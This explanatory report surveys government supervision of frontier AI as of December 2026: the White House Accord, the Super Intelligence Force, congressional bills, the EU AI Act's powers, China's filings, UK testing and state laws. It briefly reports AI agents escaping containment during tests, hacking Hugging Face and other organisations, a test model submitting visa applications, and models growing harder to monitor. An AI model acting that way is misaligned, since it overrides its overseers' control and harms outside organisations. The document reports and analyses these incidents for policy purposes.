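# Direct government supervision of frontier AI: powers, institutions and trade-offs

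## What is direct state supervision of frontier AI?

Direct state supervision of frontier AI means that public officials examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems and can delay, restrict or stop a system. The definition requires both, so it excludes an official who tests a model but can only publish a report, and a minister who could ban a model but cannot find out how it behaves. In December 2026 the United States relies mostly on a voluntary agreement between the president and six companies, while several members of Congress want to give officials binding powers.

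A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, which appears in both the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, and HB 286, a Utah bill that died this year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. But compute doesn't measure capability directly, and a smaller model trained with better methods may be as capable as a larger one.

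A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Bills often add a financial threshold to single out the largest developers. Utah's bill would have placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, sets no compute threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover a very powerful model from a new company with no sales.

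A state can intervene during a model's training, internal use, release or operation. Training comes first and is the hardest to observe from outside. Internal use, meaning the developer's own use of the model, can begin well before anyone else has access. Release is the natural checkpoint because it happens on a specific date. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, release is also the last checkpoint, because nobody can recall the copies. If the model runs only on machines the developer controls, the state can still intervene during operation, for example by having it shut down.

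It matters a good deal which of these points a law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems offered to third parties, so it might well miss a case like July's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would also allow orders against development and internal use, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

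### From self-regulation to state ownership

Under the lightest supervision, companies regulate themselves. Officials see only what a company chooses to show them and can forbid only what general law already forbids. Self-regulation can still be fairly formal. For example, Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's AI task force, may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards, as Daws reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

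Compulsory disclosure adds a legal duty to share information. Under Utah's HB 286, large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. An incident report generally tells the authorities that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped control. Under such a law, officials read documents that the developer wrote and can typically punish a missing or false one, but the developer can go ahead with the model whatever the documents contain.

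In a private audit, an outside firm checks the developer's safety measures. The auditor may see a lot, including test results and internal records. Officials see the auditor's conclusions if the law entitles them to a copy. Auditors licensed by the government are called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and officials can revoke their licences. This gives officials power over the auditor but only limited power over the developer, so private audit is indirect supervision even when the law requires it.

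In a government review, public employees examine the model itself, and the United States already has a voluntary version. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have agreed to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which evaluates them before public release. A voluntary agreement does not by itself let CAISI keep a model off the market if the results are bad. The arrangement would become full direct supervision if a law gave the reviewers that power.

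Licensing and stop orders both meet the definition, as long as officials can examine what they are ruling on. A developer that needs a licence must get permission before it trains or releases a model, so officials can demand whatever evidence they want and the developer must wait for their decision. Under a stop-order system, the developer may proceed until an official intervenes. The FRONTIER Act includes a stop order for emergencies, which is a time-limited order to suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent danger. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. Delays in licensing therefore cost developers money, while delays in issuing a stop order leave a dangerous model running. Stop orders also depend heavily on information from other sources, such as incident reports, audits or reviews.

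In the most extreme form of state involvement, the state owns the developer or builds the models itself. Officials can then see everything and forbid anything by instruction. This gives the state more control but arguably less supervision, because the people who check the model and the people who want it finished answer to the same superior. The definition of direct supervision assumes a developer separate from the state, so both arrangements fall outside it.

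### Four public roles

People who want "the government" to stop a model may have any of four public roles in mind.

Legislators write the rules and oversee the agencies that apply them. They can also compel testimony and subpoena a company's documents, but a subpoena cannot switch off a model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November elections gave Democrats both houses from January, Senator Ed Markey posted that they would need "to plant new forests" for all their subpoenas.

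Presidents and ministers direct the executive by choosing priorities, appointing agency heads and giving orders, but only within the powers that the constitution and the legislature grant them. Expert agencies carry out the examinations. In the United States, CAISI is one such agency, and it currently does much more testing than enforcement.

Police and prosecutors investigate suspected crimes and bring charges, and a court decides the outcome. They need a suspected offence before they can act, and they usually act after the harm is done. On 5 November the US Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, with the Federal Bureau of Investigation among its members. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memorandum, which is mainly about misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations,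 and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. That focus does not obviously cover a developer whose model behaves dangerously without anyone having broken a law.

In practice the roles overlap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, is an agency that also brings civil cases. But the question of who may do what remains, including in the current American arrangement.

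### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft is therefore outside the Accord, although it shares early models with CAISI.

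The signatories agreed on four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
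3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

None of the four layers involves a public official. The Accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass quite different audits. The Accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, though the text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

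After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the Accord's commitments. The companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date too. The deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but a company that misses one still faces no legal penalty under the Accord.

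The government's body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

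The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and must report to the president within 120 days, by about 12 February 2027, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report must cover AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible consequences of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also has the Force consider whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches. But officials expect industry to remain the main manager of the risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Hindustan Times article adds that the administration could extend the Force or transfer its functions to an agency.

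Within the Force, Michael handles incident reporting, Kupor critical infrastructure and Ferguson law enforcement. Its leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. The first case to reach them was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. It is less clear what the Force could do to a company that ignored the warning. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton told the broadcaster CNBC that enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. Ferguson can therefore act in his role as head of the FTC, under the laws it already enforces. The Force itself coordinates and recommends, and by the definition above neither it nor the Accord amounts to direct supervision.

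### Proposals in Congress

The table lists the main federal proposals as of early December 2026. Crowell & Moring describe most of them. The last row comes from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

| Proposal | Sponsor | Responsible body | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Commerce Department | Emergency order against a model | Introduced 23 July; revision under way |
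| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu and Moran | Homeland Security Department | Order to slow or shut down a system | In House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Casar | New federal agency | Ban, plus a pause until the agency exists | Introduced in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Rep. Khanna | Federal prosecutors, for its criminal penalties | Bar on self-improving models until safeguards exist | Planned |
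| SAFE AI Act | Sen. Warner | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Testing and verification of models | Proposed in July framework |
| Bill to put CAISI into law | Rep. Obernolte | CAISI | Legal footing and funding for the centre | Through House Science Committee in June |

Only the first two would clearly let an official stop a particular model because of what it has done or is about to do. Sanders and Casar would have Congress itself impose the ban. Their "superintelligence" also differs from Trump's. Their criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

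The FRONTIER Act is also changing. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still not out. Members of Congress have no clear consensus on which ideas a final law should include, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

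### The case for and the case against

The case for supervision starts with the developer's incentives. A developer collects the revenue from a model, while people who never bought it may suffer much of the harm if it breaks into their systems or helps someone make a weapon. The developer therefore has reason to run more risk than the public would accept, and a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals. An auditor paid by the developer can object, but only the state can force a company to admit inspectors and delay a release.

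The companies' own statements support this case. The Associated Press reports that Amodei said last year there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Such odds are guesses, but a company that quotes them is in a poor position to ask for trust. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute adds that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. However, her institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, and the need for outside scrutiny does not by itself show that government officials should provide it.

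Opponents reply that a government can slow its own developers much more easily than foreign ones. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports Trump's argument that slowing down could help Chinese companies get ahead, and that federal police and prosecutors are enough to handle anyone who misuses the technology. Clayton says "the risk of not being first is high". Officials would also have to judge systems that the developers' own specialists find hard to understand, and Clayton has no background in the tech industry. The government could also use its power to stop dangerous models to punish a company that has annoyed the president.

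The law-enforcement part of this seems the weakest, since prosecutors can charge a person who misuses a model, while this summer's incidents involved systems that escaped their developers' constraints. The point about China is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on how long a review takes and how far behind the Chinese developers are. A two-week review would use up little of a six-month lead but most of a three-week one.

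## What can authorities already do under existing law?

Some governments already have powers that Congress is still debating. The European Commission can demand a developer's documents, examine a model and take it off the European market. Chinese authorities can block a chatbot's public release. Britain's AI Security Institute has access to unreleased models only when companies agree, and US state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to disclose information.

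### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Article 53 requires providers, the companies that put these models on the EU market, to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Providers of those models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

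A provider doesn't need approval before it releases a model, and the European Commission's involvement usually starts with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask for the documentation the Act already requires, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request. This power is limited because the Commission relies on answers written by the provider.

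If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to show that earlier answers were insufficient. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

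In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how much access that means. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer that could watch the tests might train its next model on them. When the Commission picks an outside expert, it must look at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

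Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Restriction, withdrawal and recall do not have this condition, although the Commission must consider any measure "necessary and appropriate". If a provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission may make that offer binding and close the matter under Article 93(3).

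These steps take time, so the July regulation adds a faster route. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. A provider might be able to challenge this power by arguing that the Commission cannot give itself the power to block models under the two articles of the Act that the regulation cites, which cover the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines.

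The Commission can enforce these powers with fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, ignores a measure under Article 93, or refuses access to the model. Because a provider can be fined for ignoring it, a "request" to withdraw a model is closer to an order than the word suggests. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

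### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

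The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations of their models should work.

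It is slightly unclear how binding these first requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction for some AI systems under the AI Act, but calls the requests to model providers legally binding. The Act's text supports that reading, because Article 91 makes no such distinction and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". A company that wanted to resist could still cite the title to argue that it did not have to reply.

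The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the companies had to report: every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

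The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing. A Commission official accepts that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but argues that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face (quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which may help the Commission, though the drafters were presumably thinking of planned trials, not escapes. Even if the Act applies, OpenAI could contest a penalty for the Hugging Face attack itself, because it took place in mid-July, before the power to fine took effect.

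OpenAI seems to have treated the Act as relevant. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that the company notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. The notification is only weak evidence of what the Act requires, because a cautious company may notify a regulator without conceding that it had to.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

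After four months, the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its powers against the two companies. Civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go further if needed, up to market removal and fines. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The Commission has begun some of that work by setting up its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these work, its right to employee-level access will be hard to use.

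### China's filing system and the police

China checks public generative AI services before release. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Public Security and five other bodies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 imposes two duties on providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a category that in practice includes public chatbots.

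One duty is to complete a security assessment under rules that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018. The provider assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. The assessment covers how the provider verifies users' identities, keeps logs, blocks illegal content and helps the police and state security bodies with investigations. The provider then submits its report to the local cyberspace office and the local police through an online platform run by the Ministry of Public Security. Both authorities can order a new assessment or inspect the company on site.

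The other duty is to file the algorithm with the CAC. The general rules on algorithms allow a company to file shortly after launch, but for generative AI the authorities have developed a stricter procedure, in which the provincial cyberspace office examines the service before the CAC decides. A "filing" therefore works much like a licence. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample from a separate set of questions it should not answer.

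The officials also run tests of their own. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC was making companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot submit their models to a review, in which officials asked the models batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. The CAC counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024. It publishes a list of the services that pass but no similar list of refusals, so it is difficult to say how strict the system is.

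China is the clearest case of police supervising AI. Its police routinely receive the safety file, so they don't have to wait for a suspected offence. Separate inspection rules from 2018 gave them the power to enter internet companies' premises and server rooms, copy records and probe systems remotely for weaknesses. Under the Interim Measures, the authorities can also make a provider explain its training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

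But the system mainly supervises the content that models produce for the public. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", and the Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The filing system would probably not cover a Chinese counterpart to the Hugging Face case before it caused damage, although the cybersecurity and criminal laws would still apply. China thus has the strongest control over release of any country discussed here, but it is much less clear whether its control over dangerous capabilities is strong.

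### The United Kingdom: testing by consent

The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory power over developers. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

On its own, the institute can test a model that is already on sale, as any other user can, within the provider's terms of use. It can also download and examine models with published weights, publish its findings, advise ministers and release testing software for others to use. It needs a company's consent to see a model before release, test a version without the usual safeguards, or inspect unpublished weights and internal records. Leading developers promised early access at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but a company that broke the promise would face no legal penalty. The institute also could not delay a release because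 it needed more time for testing or was concerned by the results.

A reasonable argument for keeping cooperation voluntary is that a developer may show more to testers who can't punish it, and the institute can offer useful findings in return. But voluntary cooperation is least reliable when the results are bad and a competitor is about to launch. In July 2024, the government promised to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still works without them.

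Other British regulators do have binding powers, but for different purposes. The Information Commissioner's Office can order a company to stop processing personal data, and the media regulator Ofcom can fine online services that fail to deal with illegal content. Neither could easily act against a model just because it is good at hacking.

### California, New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul had the legislature's bill rewritten to follow the California law before it became final.

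| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
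| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcing official | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act describes Illinois's SB 315 and the other two as closely related state laws on frontier safety.

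SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model at release. The developer must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, which gives the state some information about systems that nobody else outside the company can see. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to publish or report, makes misleading statements, or breaks its own framework. Enforcing the framework goes further than requiring disclosure, but the developer chooses what the framework promises. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to hold a model back, even if a summary is alarming.

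New York came closer to creating such a power. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a later rewrite removed that ban.

The penalties are also small. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and a negligible share for the largest companies. The definitions leave gaps too. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so developers might not have to report a model that escapes and hacks another company without hurting anyone.

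### One national rule or a federal minimum?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would preempt state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bar applies to "new substantive obligations" on developers. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and control over what their own agencies buy. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to spare laws already in force.

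The states would keep some powers. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and to enforce the federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary's list of subjects barred to the states does not include a power to stop a model, though a court might well find that such a power conflicted with the federal scheme.

One argument for a single federal rule is that a frontier model is the same in every state. A developer that must report one incident to several offices, under different definitions and deadlines, spends time on paperwork during an emergency. A large state can also set policy for the whole country, even though people elsewhere had no vote on it. The federal rule could also be better than the state ones. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of large developers and licensed verification of the very largest, which California and New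 York do not, and the summary's definition of an incident includes loss of control without mentioning injury.

So far, however, the patchwork is fairly mild. California and New York use the same compute threshold, and a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, except in emergencies where California allows only 24. The problem would grow if many more states wrote their own versions. That has become more likely since November, when Democrats took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

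Supporters of a federal minimum want Congress to set a standard that states may exceed, as they can with the minimum wage. States can usually respond to a new risk faster than Congress, and a second enforcer is useful if a federal administration doesn't want to act. If the FRONTIER Act replaced state law as soon as it was enacted, developers' state duties could also end before some of the federal ones were finished. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write several of its main rules, so that gap could last half a year or longer.

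Trahan's revision takes this side by letting stricter state laws stand. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on, and she may go ahead without him. The new House majority could pass such a bill alone, but the 56 Democrats in the Senate would need four Republicans to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill.

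A federal minimum has its own drafting problem, because a state law can be stricter than the federal one in one respect and looser in another. New York's 72-hour deadline is tighter than California's usual 15 days, but a state could combine a short deadline with a narrow definition of an incident. Unless the bill included a clear test for whether such a law was more or less stringent than the federal one, a judge would probably have to decide after a developer sued.

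## What would government review before release involve?

In a pre-deployment review, government officials examine a model before its developer releases it. The United States has a voluntary scheme for this under an executive order, and three bills in Congress would make some kind of review compulsory. All three lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

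### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" if it is good enough at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, sets the threshold with the help of classified tests. The order uses measured capability to decide which models are covered, while most bills use training compute. But hacking is the only capability it considers, so a model that was poor at hacking and dangerously good at biology would not be covered.

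The voluntary framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who might use the model to find weaknesses in hospital or power networks before attackers have the same tool. The public release may come weeks after this limited early release.

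The order does not require developers to act on the results. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can decline to take part, withdraw partway through, or release a model that alarmed the testers. President Biden's 2023 order went further in one respect by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

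The length of the review was contentious even though participation is voluntary. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). One explanation is that the scheme may be less voluntary in practice. TechTarget points out that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. That pressure could lead companies to submit models for review, but it gives officials no clear way to hold back a release.

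### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained on the day of the order that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to the government technology publication MeriTalk, the procedure would work like this:

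1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before a covered model's first release, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, its safety tests and the plans for deployment. The developer must do so again before it deploys a substantially modified version.
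3. The NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The agency has 30 days and may extend the review once, by another 30.
5. The developer may generally deploy the model only if it implements the NSA's recommendations. If the government fails to finish the review in time, the developer may deploy anyway.

Despite the name, a developer generally can't ignore a recommendation. It is less clear whether the NSA could recommend that a developer never release a model. If it could, the Act would work much like a licensing system. If it could only recommend repairs, the developer would always have some way to release the model, although repairing a dangerous enough model might take years.

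The deadline clause limits the agency's power. A drug company must wait until the Food and Drug Administration decides, but Gottheimer's procedure looks more like American merger control, in which companies notify the authorities, wait 30 days and may then close the deal if nobody has objected or asked for more information. The deadline protects developers from a slow or hostile agency, and fits Gottheimer's claim that his bill "isn't about stopping AI". But an understaffed NSA would let models through unexamined, and a president who disliked the reviews could prevent them by leaving posts empty. The deadline may be somewhat flexible, since merging companies often withdraw and refile to give the authorities more time, and a developer that wanted a clean result might do the same.

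Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA would have "full access", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, though that could mean anything from a version of the model without safeguards to its weights. The NSA knows a great deal about breaking into computers, but it would presumably need help from elsewhere in the government on biological and radiological weapons.

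### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: compulsory tests without a pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the work to the Energy Department, whose laboratories already design and maintain nuclear weapons. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025 and were still seeking a vote on it a year later, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In a letter to congressional leaders, they cited the summer's hacking by AI agents and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

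The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must take part in a testing programme and hand over what the Secretary of Energy asks for, which may include code, training data and weights. Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying, and the fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day.

Energy Department testers would look for a much wider range of dangers than the NSA would, including loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by a model to deceive its operators. They would also look for "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which is hard to test in a laboratory because it depends on how millions of people use the technology.

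After the tests, the developer gets a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that has taken part and handed over its materials can apparently release a model however bad the report is. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests. The department could argue that a developer that releases a model halfway through testing has not "participated", which would mean developers had to wait for as long as the tests took. A judge might have to decide whether that reading is right.

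*Review* (2025), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, concludes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight and no new money, but calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill's text supports that prediction, since it requires the Secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The programme must also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

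A more immediate worry is the security of model weights. Trump's order makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. S. 2938 has no comparable clause, even though its testers could hold copies of every leading American model in one place.

Other senators wanted the blocking power that S. 2938 lacks. In September, negotiators from both parties were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also give AI companies a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions) and override state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

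### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: stop first, review later

Under the proposals so far, developers keep training models while officials test them. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has established "clear rules and model review processes", according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The pause would cover systems trained on more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee.

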